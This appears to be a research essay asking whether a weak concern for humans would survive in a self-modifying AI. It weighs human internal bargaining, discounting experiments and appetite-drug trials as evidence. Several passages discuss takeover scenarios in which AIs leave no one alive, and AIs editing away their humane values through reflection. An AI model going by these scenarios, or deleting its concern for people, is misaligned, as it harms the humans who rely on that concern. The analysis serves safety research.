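# Disanalogies between human internal bargaining and value coalitions in self-modifying AI

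## The inference from human minds to AI, and three ways it could fail

A value coalition is a set of distinct values in one mind that jointly determine what it does. Most people's values form one. For example, a woman might care mainly about her work and slightly about birds. She chooses work nearly every time the two conflict, and she has never taken a day off for the spring migration. Still, she keeps a feeder outside the kitchen window and walks the long way round a lake when herons are nesting on the short way. Her interest in birds has lasted thirty years, even though it is a weak value, meaning one with little influence on choices compared with the others in the same mind.

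Some writers on artificial intelligence expect advanced AI systems to have coalitions of this kind too, because training may leave a system with many values rather than one, and these might include a faint concern for human beings. Whether such a value would last is disputed. People are the obvious evidence, but they differ from AI systems in three ways that could undermine the comparison: the human body and evolution keep restoring human drives, people cannot rewrite their own minds, and human lives are short.

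### The inference

The argument from people to AI has three steps:

1. Human minds hold many minor motives beside a few strong ones.
2. These minor motives survive years of conflict with the stronger ones.
3. So weak values in an AI would probably survive too.

A very small concern for humans might decide whether a powerful AI spares them. Similarly, horses outlasted their economic usefulness because some people enjoy having them around, as Soares observes in *But why would the AI kill us?* According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AIs that held effectively all power would probably leave no one alive if they had neither this kind of motive nor an outside incentive to spare people. This is why writers argue over whether even slight kindness would last.

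Step 1 has the best support. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified ten basic values from a 56-item questionnaire completed by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. A later version, with 57 items and 6,059 participants in 10 countries, raised the number to 19, as *Whose Values?* (2025) recounts. In Schwartz's theory, the values form a circle, with compatible motivations next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. The exact number matters little because the circle is a continuum, like the colours, and a researcher could divide it differently. Research on moral judgment also finds more than one motive. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) cites a study by Graham and colleagues in which moral judgments fell along several separable dimensions, and experiments by Gawronski and colleagues in which people facing moral dilemmas drew on both consequences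 and moral norms. None of this work examines motives as minor as a liking for herons or tracks how long a motive lasts.

The evidence for step 2 is mostly everyday observation, along with theories of internal bargaining. These theories use negotiation to model how competing motives in one mind settle on a course of action. The psychiatrist George Ainslie built a well-known account of self-control on this idea.

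The usual inference from human psychology to AI relies on shard theory, a research programme started by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. The theory holds that a value is a context-dependent influence on decisions, formed by reinforcement (learning from reward). CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, gives the example of a friend's smile, which activates the brain's reward system. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke. This forms a "friendship-shard", which inclines the person to spend time with the friend again when the friend is near. In a wiki entry on the theory, Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as computations in both biological and artificial neural networks, so the same account should apply to an AI that learns from reward. They add that some shards may be sophisticated enough for a theorist to model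 them as players in a negotiation.

Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, uses the negotiation picture to explain why most people refuse heroin although they know how rewarding it is. They foresee that their other values would go unserved afterwards, and those values still influence the decision enough to prevent it. One reader objected that an agent with a single goal would also refuse heroin, to protect that goal, so the example is poor evidence for bargaining specifically. The objection seems right. Udell is still hopeful about AI. If training gives an AI some human values among many alien ones, the human values would represent humanity within it, and even a small fraction of what a powerful AI controls would be a great deal. Udell also wrote that shard theory would probably not work out.

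### Three differences between people and AI

#### Physiology and evolution

A person can decide to stop caring about food and still get hungry hours later. According to shard theory, the genome specifies simple reward circuits beneath the cortex that respond to sugar on the tongue regardless of what the person has decided, so each meal strengthens the desire for food again.

Evolution also influenced which motives people have. Soares argues in *Niceness is unnatural* (2022) that humans are kind because their kinder ancestors had more children, and that the particular form of human kindness depends on details of the ancestral environment and the brain. He gives the example of empathy, which may arise because people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain easily causes them pain. An AI with a different architecture might develop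 nothing like empathy, even with similar training.

This difference threatens the move from step 2 to step 3. If the body sustains a motive, the motive's survival is not evidence that bargaining protects weak motives, and a similar motive without that bodily support might disappear. It is less clear how widely this applies. No gland maintains an interest in herons, yet the woman by the lake still has hers. Perhaps each heron she sees gives her a little fresh reward. Her interest would then depend more on herons than on physiology, and an AI could have an equivalent for as long as its training kept rewarding the value. Weak values can also persist without upkeep, as they do in a neural network that nobody alters.

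#### The inability to rewrite oneself

In reflection, an agent examines its own values and decides which to keep, change or drop. In self-modification, it changes its own goals, decision rules, instructions or parameters (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts). People are fairly good at reflection but bad at self-modification. For example, a man may decide at forty that he would be better off without his taste for gossip, but still have it at sixty.

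Suber (2002), in *Saving Machines From Themselves*, notes that humans can already alter their deep structure with drugs and surgery, but not precisely enough to make deep changes. Proposals for advanced AI go much further. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, describes systems that would change their policies, memories and models of themselves, as well as the evaluators and validators they use to judge changes.

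People may have kept their minor motives only because they couldn't delete them, which would directly undermine step 3. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggested in a reply to Udell that an AI might modify itself to be more coherent and erase some of its desires in the process, possibly including those that concern human flourishing, just as people would erase a craving for junk food if they could. Another reader of the same post guessed that, given the power, they would keep a few large goals and delete everything else, including the desire for good food. This is one person's guess about a power nobody has had, but others might plausibly share it. Byrnes allowed that a strong preference against such edits might prevent them, but he wanted to see a plan for instilling it before relying on it.

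An AI's ability to edit its own values does not determine which value loses. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI will use its current preferences to choose its future ones. An AI that has an impulse like curiosity, but isn't fond of the impulse, may conclude that explicitly calculating the value of new information works better and remove the impulse. Humans would mostly refuse that trade, because they value curiosity for its own sake.

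So the influence that matters is the one a value has when the agent judges its own values, which can differ from its influence on everyday choices. Soares gives an example in which the weaker motive wins. Someone who greatly enjoys sneering at a rival group, but has a faint doubt about it, reflects and gives up the sneering. Soares uses the example to show that a small difference can have large effects once reflection begins. It also shows that a value can be outweighed in almost every ordinary choice and still prevail when the agent decides what to become.

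The ability to self-modify also does not guarantee that an AI will use it. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) wrote that AIs of the time could not remake themselves at will, any more than people can, because they did not understand their own parameters. They expected AIs to gain this ability and use it to improve themselves. Salib (2024) had already disputed the second point in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, arguing that an AI capable of improving itself may have good reasons not to.

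#### Short lives

In a human, a weak value faces only a few decades of conflict. An AI might run for centuries, and it might also go through many changes in a short time, which could matter more than its age. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that began to reflect could, in an afternoon, undo its developers' early progress toward humane goals.

This difference threatens step 2. If an interest in birds survives thirty years of competition with a career, that is weak evidence that it would survive a thousand years, or a million rounds of revision. Nobody has observed a human mind for longer than a lifetime, so many motives that look permanent may not have had time to fade.

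A long life could also help a weak value survive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI which modifies itself for long enough will settle into a "reflective equilibrium", a state in which its core preferences change little or not at all. A weak value would be in danger before that point, but fairly secure if it lasted until then.

### Four fates of a weak value

The inference depends on the word "survive," which is vague. At least four different things can happen to a weak value, and they have very different consequences for anyone who depends on it.

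In the best of them the agent keeps the value and gives it a share of its resources. Suppose the woman has 55 hours a week to divide between work and birds. She scores each activity and multiplies the score by a weight, a number that stands for how much the value counts when she adds the scores up: 10 for work and 1 for birds. Suppose too that each further hour of either activity adds less than the hour before, so that the score grows as the logarithm of the hours. She then does best by maximising

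10 × log(hours of work) + 1 × log(hours with birds),

and the answer is 50 hours for work and 5 for birds. The split follows the weights exactly.

She may instead keep the value but give it no time. If each hour adds as much as the one before, so that an hour of work always contributes 10 and an hour with birds always contributes 1, the best division is 55 hours of work and none with birds. She still cares about birds as much as she did in the first calculation, because her weights have not changed. A small weight therefore guarantees a small share only under particular assumptions about how the scores grow. A value can also drop out of a single decision because the person doesn't think of it, which *Internal Pluralism* considers more likely when a judgment demands little deliberation or accountability. The paper's model could represent this by counting only priorities above a certain weight,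 or only the few heaviest.

The third fate is reinterpretation, where a value keeps its name or origin but the agent changes its mind about what the value requires. The woman might come to believe that caring about birds means protecting rare species, and start supporting a cull of gulls to save terns, even though her concern for birds may be stronger than ever. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that people who say they want to preserve nature would probably, given the technology, remove some of its horrors, such as larvae that eat living animals from the inside.

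The last case is removal, which deletes a value so that it no longer affects any choice. From outside, removing a value can look the same as giving it no hours, until circumstances change. If the woman retires and work no longer competes for her time, an interest in birds that she had given no time for decades can fill her week, but an interest she had removed would not come back. Soares describes an AI that is nice only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. If it noticed the inconsistency, it could become consistent either by extending the niceness to people it cannot see or by discarding it.

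Of the four, only removal plainly contradicts the claim that weak values survive. But for Udell's hope to be met, the value must also keep a share, and keep roughly the meaning that humans would give it.

### Three questions to ask of any weak value

Each of the three differences suggests a question that applies equally to a person, a mathematical model and a working AI system.

1. Who can change the value? The answer might be the agent itself, one part of the agent, a doctor, a developer, or a training process that nobody is steering. It also matters where the value sits. Perrier argues that whatever part of a system does the modifying must itself stay unmodified while the change takes place. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself, holds fixed the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial. A weak value might belong to the part that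 judges a change, or only to the part that lies open to editing.

2. What restores the value if something weakens it? Hunger comes back after a fast because the body brings it back. Other candidates are fresh experience, other people, further training and a saved copy of an earlier version. It makes a difference whether the agent can switch the restoring process off.

3. How often does something put the value to the test? A test is any occasion on which the agent could lose the value or change its meaning: a choice in which acting on it is expensive, a review of the agent's own goals, a round of retraining. Years are a poor unit for counting these, since one system may face more of them in a day than a person does in a lifetime.

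## A person resisting a drink: bargaining without the power to delete a motive

A man likes drinking on Friday evenings, and he likes having a clear head on Sunday mornings, when he takes his daughter swimming. One drink on a Friday always turns into several, so he can't have both. From Monday to Thursday he plans not to drink on Friday, but when Friday evening comes, he drinks. George Ainslie's theory of self-control explains why he does this and how some people in his position stop. It treats self-control as internal bargaining in which no motive can delete another.

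The parties in Ainslie's bargain are interests that dominate at different times. On Friday evening, the wish to drink is the man's strongest motive, so the bargain differs from a contest between a strong value and a weak one. The theory can explain how a motive survives repeated defeat, but it explains much less about a motive that is always weak, such as a slight liking for herons.

### How a preference reverses

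The theory starts from hyperbolic discounting, which means valuing a reward roughly in inverse proportion to its delay. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, uses the formula

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the reward's value if it came at once, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose that k is 1 per day, that the drink is worth 50 when it is in front of him, and that the clear head is worth 100 but comes a day and a half later. A week ahead, the drink is worth 50/(1 + 7), or 6.25, and the clear head 100/(1 + 8.5), or 10.5, so he plans to stay sober. On Friday evening the drink is worth its full 50 and the clear head only 100/(1 + 1.5), which is 40. The switch comes half a day before the drink, on Friday morning, though he has learned nothing new about alcohol or swimming.

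Economists usually assume exponential discounting instead, in which a reward loses the same fraction of its value with each day of delay. The ratio between the values of the drink and the clear head would then be the same on Monday as on Friday night. A person who discounted this way might drink every week or never, but he would not break his own plans and would not need willpower.

Reversals are easy to produce. In a review of Ainslie's 2001 book *Breakdown of Will*, the philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures describes how Ainslie asks rooms full of people whether they would rather have a $100 cheque they can cash now or a $200 cheque they can cash in three years. More than half usually choose the $100. When he moves both dates back by six years, almost everyone chooses the $200.

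The psychologists Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello looked for reversals more carefully in 2001. They used auctions to find, for each student, a smaller and a larger sum of money such that the student preferred the smaller sum today to the larger sum in six days, but preferred the larger sum in 16 days to the smaller sum in ten days. Because they searched until they found such a pair, the study shows that reversals exist but not how common they are.

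In *Willpower with and without effort* (2021), Ainslie acknowledges that exponential curves fit the financial choices of about half of adult subjects better than hyperbolic ones. He thinks these people discounted hyperbolically as children and learned to compensate. That may be right, since experimenters find hyperbolic curves in children and other animals, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because an adult who discounts exponentially then counts as someone whose self-control has worked.

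### From one Friday to many

The man does better if he can decide about several Fridays together. Valued on the first Friday evening, five clear heads total 64.1 and five drinks total 63.6, so sobriety wins by a little. Four weeks are not enough, because the clear heads total 60.8 and the drinks 61.9. The drink leads by 10 in the first week's choice, and the clear head leads by only a few points in each later one, so it takes four later choices to make up the difference.

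This depends on the shape of the discount curve. Ainslie compares a series of rewards, each worth 10 and spaced ten time units apart, under two curves that both give the first reward a present value of 1.0. With exponential discounting, the first four rewards are worth 1.11 together, and adding more rewards never brings the total to 1.2. With hyperbolic discounting, the first four are worth 2.15 and the first ten are worth 3.08, because distant rewards keep enough value to influence a choice now.

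But the man doesn't have to choose for all five Fridays at once. On Friday evening, his best plan is to drink tonight and stay sober for the next four weeks, which is worth 74.1. Permanent sobriety is worth 64.1, permanent drinking 63.6, and abstaining tonight but drinking on the other four Fridays 53.6.

These four outcomes have the same order as the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here the players are the same man on successive Fridays. When two people play repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can keep them cooperating. A later self cannot punish an earlier one, so Ainslie proposes a different threat. If the man drinks tonight, he becomes less confident that he will stay sober in future, and without that confidence he has little reason to hold out next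 week either.

He must therefore treat each choice as a precedent. A personal rule, such as "I don't drink on Fridays", groups the choices together and defines what counts as a lapse. Only his own prediction of what he will do enforces it. Ainslie illustrates this with a thought experiment by his colleague John Monterosso, in which a smoker trying to quit learns from an angel that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow whatever she does now. She may as well have a cigarette today. The same is true if the angel tells her that she will never smoke again after today. Resisting makes sense only while her future smoking is in doubt and today's choice bears on it.

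The drink example shows how strong that link must be. Abstaining tonight costs the man 10. In return he protects the amount by which his later clear heads outweigh his later drinks, and this grows with the number of Fridays the rule covers:

| Fridays covered | All clear heads | All drinks | Fall in the chance of later sobriety that makes a lapse too costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.8 | 61.9 | no fall is enough |
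| 5 | 64.1 | 63.6 | 95 percentage points |
| 10 | 74.2 | 68.8 | 65 points |
| 52 | 97.9 | 80.8 | 37 points |

With five Fridays at stake, the rule holds only if he believes that one drink would almost certainly ruin the other four. If a year of Fridays is at stake, it is enough for him to believe that one drink would moderately reduce his confidence that he will abstain on the rest. A longer future therefore strengthens the rule against the short-term motive, which is relevant to agents that live much longer than people.

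Rules fail when exceptions are plausible. The man may decide that New Year's Eve doesn't count, and then that his birthday doesn't either. Ainslie thinks this is why people find it easier to give up a substance entirely than to moderate it. He cites studies in which most smokers and about half of alcoholics eventually quit, while only 5% of overweight dieters kept their weight down. A dieter has to eat something, and no obvious line separates enough from too much. Hunger and nicotine craving also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

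### Does bundling work?

Kirby and Guastello then offered their students the same choice five times, ten days apart. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) reports that 33% switched to the larger, later sum when they knew the choice would recur but could choose freely each time. The figure was 46% among students who were also told that their present choice was the best indication of their later ones, and 84% among students who had to choose once for all five occasions. The gap between 33% and 46% was too small to rule out chance in a sample of that size, so the experiment is good evidence for bundling but only weak evidence for the effect of precedent.

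Rats choosing between amounts of sugar water also waited for the larger amount more often when one choice fixed the next three trials, so bundling does not need language or culture. In *Choice bundling, unpacked*, Stein and Madden (2021) asked 252 adults to choose between a hypothetical $500 now and $1,000 later, paid in one, three or nine instalments with the totals unchanged. The delay participants would accept for the larger amount rose from 266 days with one instalment to 443 with three and 715 with nine. The hyperbolic formula predicted these averages closely, but individuals varied too much for the researchers to confirm that the predictions and results were equivalent.

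The review *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* lists four experiments on bundling, three of which made people more patient. Ainslie recounts that in one of them, smokers became more patient just from hearing that their present choice predicted later ones, while non-smokers did not change. This result is probably the best direct evidence for the role of precedent.

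An experiment by Khan and Dhar (2007), in *Where There Is a Way, Is There a Will?*, suggests the opposite. They offered 80 students a free rental of either a highbrow film or a lowbrow one, which the students regarded as more tempting but less worthwhile. Among those who expected to choose only once, 57.5% took a lowbrow film, compared with 80% of those who expected to choose again the following week. Khan and Dhar propose that people expect to be good next time, which relieves the guilt of indulging now. A separate experiment found these expectations too optimistic.

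The students had adopted the "just this once" plan, which is also the one the Friday drinker uses most often. A series of choices strengthens self-control only if the person believes that today's choice predicts the rest, and people often believe the opposite. Ainslie's theory allows for this but can't predict which belief a person will hold. He accepts that limitation and argues that self-prediction feeds back on itself so readily that nobody could calculate a person's choice from the incentives alone.

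### Rival accounts

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole accept personal rules but think Ainslie leaves a gap: why should drinking today make drinking next week more likely? Their answer is self-reputation. A person does not know how strong his will is, and later he cannot accurately recall how a craving felt, so he judges his willpower from what he did. In their model, a weak-willed person resists if

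c/β − (B − b) ≤ δλ[V(no lapse) − V(lapse)].

On the left, c is the cost of the craving, and β is his strength of will, a number below 1 that makes the cost feel larger. B is the later benefit of holding out, and b is the smaller benefit of trying and giving up. The right-hand side is the value of a good reputation with himself. V is the value to him of the next period, which depends on whether he remembers a lapse, δ discounts that value for time, and λ is the probability that he will remember a lapse. The model predicts that self-control rises with self-confidence and with a better memory for lapses. It also predicts overly strict rules, because someone afraid of looking weak to himself may treat every trivial choice as a test.

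The dispute matters for an agent that can inspect itself. If it could read its own β directly, it would learn nothing new about its willpower from its behaviour, and self-reputation would no longer give it a reason to resist. Bénabou and Tirole consider a version in which the person knows his own willpower and the game never ends, but they reject it because infinitely many patterns of behaviour would be stable and the person could always forgive himself after a lapse. Ainslie's version requires uncertainty only about future choices, but an agent that could predict those exactly would be in the same position as the smoker with the angel.

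Dual-self models instead divide the mind into two subagents, parts modelled as having their own goals. In the best-known version, by Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, a farsighted "planner" restrains a shortsighted "doer". Later versions give the planner a separate supply of willpower or place the two in different parts of the brain, and some imaging studies found regions that responded mainly to imminent rewards. Ainslie cites later studies in which all the regions that value rewards also responded to delayed ones. He also doubts that willpower is a supply that runs down. Orthodox Jews who smoke during the week report that abstaining on the Sabbath takes little effort, which is hard to explain if resisting a strong craving always uses up a lot of willpower.

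Ainslie's 2021 article distinguishes resolve, which ties a choice to larger stakes, from suppression, which keeps attention away from the temptation. It compares resolve to attaching an unpopular measure to a popular bill, and suppression to a legislative chairman declining to recognise the opposition. Neither strategy removes the competing motive, and Ainslie considers suppression too unstable to sustain a long-term plan.

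Michael Bratman, as summarised by Scott-Kakures, objects that the man's abstaining last Friday may be evidence that he will abstain tonight, but is not obviously a reason to abstain. Someone who consults his record to find out what he will do seems to be forecasting rather than deciding. This objection challenges Ainslie's claim to explain rational choice more than his claim to describe what people do.

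### Why the losing motive survives

A successful rule doesn't change the drink's value on Friday evening. The comparison for that evening alone is still 50 to 40 in the drink's favor, and the man abstains because he also counts the later Fridays. The wish to drink returns whenever a drink is near. Short of taking a drug that dulls the craving, he has no way to delete that wish, so his sober self can only outweigh it again each week.

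In *Recursive Self-Prediction in Self-Control and its Failure*, Ainslie (2009) claims more generally that contradictory motives can coexist in one person because none of them dominates at all times. Each wins at some distance from its reward, and winning keeps it going. He expects options that never win to drop out eventually.

This second remark implies that weak values may not survive. The craving for a drink survives because at some hour it is the strongest motive. In Ainslie's theory, nothing would maintain a value that lost on every occasion, however near or far its reward was. The woman's interest in herons can survive on these terms only because it sometimes wins, as when the longer path takes five extra minutes. A slight concern for humans that was always outweighed would be less likely to survive than a craving for whiskey.

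It is unclear how fast a motive fades when it stops winning. Bénabou and Tirole quote Ainslie's observation that people with addictions report intense urges after years of abstinence. That seems to conflict with the idea that unsuccessful options drop out, unless the body sustains the craving or the occasional rationalised exception counts as a win.

Controlling impulses too completely can also reduce enjoyment. In *An Efficient Will Undermines Appetite*, a chapter of *Breakdown of Will*, Ainslie begins with Benjamin Franklin's remark that the poor man walks to find meat for his stomach and the rich man to find a stomach for his meat. According to the book, as quoted in Scattered Thoughts' *notes on breakdown of will* (2017), the will works best on tasks with regular, clear-cut steps. Such steps make a reward easy to anticipate, and anticipation uses up appetite before the reward arrives.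 A man who organised every pleasure by rule might get everything he planned and enjoy little of it. So a farsighted person has some reason to leave room for surprise and delay, though this protects appetite in general, not any particular motive.

### If he could change the curve

Ainslie believes that people cannot directly alter how they discount the future. He argues that if they could, they would abuse the power. A child, for example, would make her birthday feel one month away instead of two, creating pleasure out of nothing. He suspects that the discount curve is too basic to human motivation for evolution to replace it now.

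An artificial agent might be able to change its own motives, and it would have good reason to do so. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes an agent that cares only about the next two steps. At each step it can collect a reward or wait for a slightly larger one. It always plans to collect at the next step, but when that step arrives it decides to wait again, so it never receives a reward.

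An agent's plans stay consistent in every environment only if the relative weights it gives to future dates never change. If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, only exponential discounting meets this condition. But any agent can become consistent by assigning today's weights to calendar dates and keeping them fixed.

The result for the Friday drinker depends on when he freezes the weights. On Thursday evening the clear head leads the drink by 28.6 to 25. If he freezes the weights then, the drink never overtakes it, and he stays sober this Friday and every Friday after. If he waits until Friday evening, he freezes them with the drink ahead by 50 to 40 for tonight and the clear head ahead by 10.5 to 6.25 for next week. He then has one last drink and never drinks on a Friday again. This is the "just this once" plan, which he could not trust himself to follow before. Editing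 the weights favours whichever interest is stronger at the time, and here it also ends the bargaining, because no later self will want to reopen the question.

Binding oneself is a milder remedy, and even pigeons can do it. In an experiment Ainslie published in 1974, pigeons that pecked a red key got a small reward quickly but lost a larger, later one. Some learned to peck a green key beforehand, whose only effect was to stop the red key from appearing. Lattimore and Hutter's agent can do something similar if it knows how its weights will change. In one of their examples, it can take a certain reward of 8 now or try for 9, but its next self would prefer an outcome that its present self values at only 5, so it takes the 8. People bind themselves clumsily, by handing over a wallet or announcing a resolution to friends. A program that could lock its own future options might bind itself easily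 and without loopholes.

Neither freezing the weights nor binding removes the wish to drink. With his weights fixed on Thursday, the man would still drink on any Friday before a Sunday when he wasn't swimming, if a clear head that morning were worth only 40 to him. He would still weigh his liking for alcohol, but it would no longer grow stronger as the evening approached.

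## Appetite drugs and hormone treatment: human drives when the body stops enforcing them

The Friday drinker could outweigh his wish to drink, or commit in advance to not drinking, but he could not make the drink worth less to him on Friday evening. Some medicines seem to lower that value. If a drug cut it from 50 to 35, he would prefer a clear head, worth 40 that evening, all week and would need no rule.

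Appetite drugs and hormone treatments are about as close as people come to self-modification. Someone who takes one changes the strength of a motive instead of resisting it. Trials measure the effects, sometimes including what happens after treatment stops, so they partly test whether human motives last only because people can't edit them. However, these treatments change motives only crudely, and the drives they act on are strong.

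### How the body enforces hunger

A man who loses weight on a diet for months usually gets hungrier, regardless of what he thinks about it. Fat cells release the hormone leptin roughly in proportion to the fat they hold. As he loses fat, his leptin falls, and cells in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, respond by increasing his appetite. The gut affects appetite over shorter periods. After a meal, cells in the small intestine release GLP-1, a hormone that reduces appetite. Some brain areas involved in reward also produce it.

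To explain why decisions don't change such drives, Steven Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience, including the cortex, and a small innate part. In *New version of intro to brain-like AGI safety*, he argues that the brain's reward function, which makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, centres on the hypothalamus and brainstem. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes this innate part as a fairly static set of rules from early in the evolution of the species. The dieter's plans belong to the part that learns, so they can keep him out of the kitchen, but they don't change the rules that make food attractive when his fat stores run down.

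Evolution enforces the drive across generations. Even if a man permanently rid himself of hunger, his children would still be born with it, because he would have changed his brain and not the genes that build the circuits for hunger.

### Turning hunger down

Semaglutide imitates GLP-1 and lasts long enough in the body to be injected once a week. In the STEP 1 trial, 1,961 adults with obesity or excess weight took it or a placebo for 68 weeks. All of them had counselling on diet and exercise, so the placebo group's weight loss is a rough measure of what advice and effort achieved without the drug. According to *Integrated Management of Cardiovascular–Renal–Hepatic–Metabolic Syndrome*, the semaglutide group lost 14.9% of their body weight and the placebo group lost 2.4%.

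Wilding, Batterham and colleagues (2022), in *Weight regain and cardiometabolic effects after withdrawal of semaglutide*, followed 327 trial participants for a year after their injections and counselling stopped. Those who had taken semaglutide had lost 17.3% of their weight by the end of treatment, then regained 11.6 percentage points, about two thirds of the loss. But 48% of them were still at least 5% below their starting weight, compared with 23% of the placebo group.

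Because the counselling ended at the same time as the drug, this study can't separate the two effects. An earlier trial, STEP 4, can separate them because it continued the counselling for all participants. Everyone took semaglutide for 20 weeks and lost an average of 10.6% of their body weight. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. *Weight Regain After Liraglutide, Semaglutide or Tirzepatide Interruption* reports that over the next 48 weeks, those who stayed on the drug lost another 7.9% and those who switched gained 6.9%.

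Weight is only an indirect measure of hunger, but Wilding and colleagues note that weight loss triggers biological changes that make the weight harder to keep off. The simplest reading is that semaglutide suppresses hunger while it is in the body but leaves the mechanisms that produce it intact, even after more than a year.

### Turning down a craving for alcohol

Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses of the drug or a placebo to 48 adults who were not trying to drink less. Over nine weeks, craving fell more in the semaglutide group, with a standardised effect of 0.39 (the researchers count 0.30 as medium and 0.50 as large). Participants on the drug also drank less on the days when they drank, but they drank on just as many days, and the fall in their average consumption over all days was small enough that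 it could be due to chance.

The same trial included a laboratory session that bears on Ainslie's theory of impatience. Participants could earn money by putting off their first drink for up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less, but the drug had no detectable effect on how long people delayed drinking or whether they drank at all. It seems to have lowered the value of drinking more than it raised their patience, although an effect on patience could easily go undetected in a trial this small.

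A larger trial enrolled people who did want to change. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, treated 108 patients with obesity for 26 weeks and offered them all cognitive behavioural therapy. Heavy drinking days fell from about 17 in 30 to about five with semaglutide and about nine with placebo. Craving fell by 9.2 points on a 30-point scale with semaglutide and by 6.1 with placebo, so therapy and the patients' own efforts may account for much of the improvement.

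Many patients could probably guess which treatment they had, since 57% of the semaglutide group reported nausea, compared with 7% of the placebo group. But a blood marker of alcohol use fell in the semaglutide group and stayed flat in the placebo group. Guessing could have produced that difference only by changing how much people drank. The result is less certain for thinner people. All but one of the participants in the 2025 semaglutide trial were overweight or obese, and an earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, found no overall effect on heavy drinking, only a reduction among participants with obesity.

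These treatments can change drives they weren't meant to change. Interest in GLP-1 drugs for alcohol grew partly because people who took them for weight or diabetes reported drinking less without intending to. A weak value in a self-modifying AI could similarly disappear as a side effect of an edit aimed at something else, even if nobody decided to remove it.

People also don't always weaken a motive when they can. Five members of the placebo group in the 2026 trial dropped out because they had obtained semaglutide on prescription, so some people badly want to reduce their cravings. Yet Hendershot and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of American adults with alcohol use disorder take any medication for it. Stigma and ignorance of the available drugs explain some of that, so the low figure doesn't show that the rest want to keep their cravings.

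### Losing a drive one would rather keep

Testosterone makes most prostate cancers grow, so doctors often suppress it, which usually reduces sexual desire too. A meta-analysis of nine studies, conducted by Corona and colleagues and summarised in *Impact of neoadjuvant relugolix on patient-reported sexual function and bother*, found that the treatment raised the risk of reduced libido almost sixfold. Patients accept this side effect to control the cancer, and few seek it for its own sake.

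*Sexuality in the light of awareness of approaching mortality* draws on interviews with seriously ill patients, some of whom had less than two weeks to live. Several grieved the loss of desire itself. One man, who said he had been intensely sexual, described the injections that suppressed his testosterone as among the hardest blows he had suffered. Other patients still felt desire but could no longer act on it.

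Surveys often don't distinguish between these two losses. Helgason, Adolfsson and colleagues (1996), in *Waning sexual function*, sent questionnaires to 431 Swedish men with prostate cancer and 435 other men of similar age. Most were distressed by their declining sexual capacity, and severe distress was more common among the patients. The men without cancer differed widely in how willing they were to give up sexual function for a longer life.

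The grieving patient had lost the desire but still valued it, so a person's judgment of a drive can outlast the drive. He would presumably have taken the desire back if he could have done so without helping the cancer grow. When a value loses its force, a mind may still have other values that give it reason to restore the lost one.

A suppressed drive can return only if something of it remains. When a man stops taking injections that lower testosterone, his level often recovers, though slowly and sometimes incompletely. Surgery on the testicles lowers it permanently. Doctors regard the two treatments as close enough alternatives that Dissing, Fode and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Quality of Life and Sexual Function*, could randomly assign 57 men to one or the other. Even surgery leaves in place the brain circuits that respond to testosterone, so neither treatment removes the drive in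 the strict sense. Medicine has no procedure that deletes one motive and leaves the rest alone.

Other people would be glad to lose the drive that this patient mourned. Douglas (2011), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, describes a serial philanderer who stays away from certain bars because he doesn't want the desires they provoke. He also imagines a judge who knows that his racist upbringing still biases his sentencing and could take a drug to reduce the bias. The philanderer and the cancer patient have much the same drive, but it fits differently with everything else they care about. That fit seems to be a better predictor than the drive's strength of whether a person would edit it out.

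### Which traits would people agree to change?

Patients can choose only from the changes medicine offers, but psychologists have studied what people would choose if they had more options. In *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008) asked young, healthy people in four studies which of their own traits they would enhance with a drug. They were much more reluctant to enhance traits that seemed fundamental to who they were, such as social comfort, than traits like concentration. Douglas cites a survey of nineteen traits, in which people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

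When an advertisement's slogan presented a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change minor ones. How strongly people protect their central traits may therefore depend on whether an edit seems to change them or to make them more themselves.

A later study, *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair* (Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues, 2018), also found people reluctant to alter their own core traits, but only slightly. It asked 894 people about an imaginary brain stimulator with no side effects. On average, participants were as willing to alter core traits, including kindness and empathy, as peripheral ones such as reflexes and rote memory. But half of them were answering about other people. The study's statistical model implies that those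 answering about themselves were less willing to alter core traits than peripheral ones, by about a sixth of a point on a five-point scale, and that those answering about others were more willing by about the same amount.

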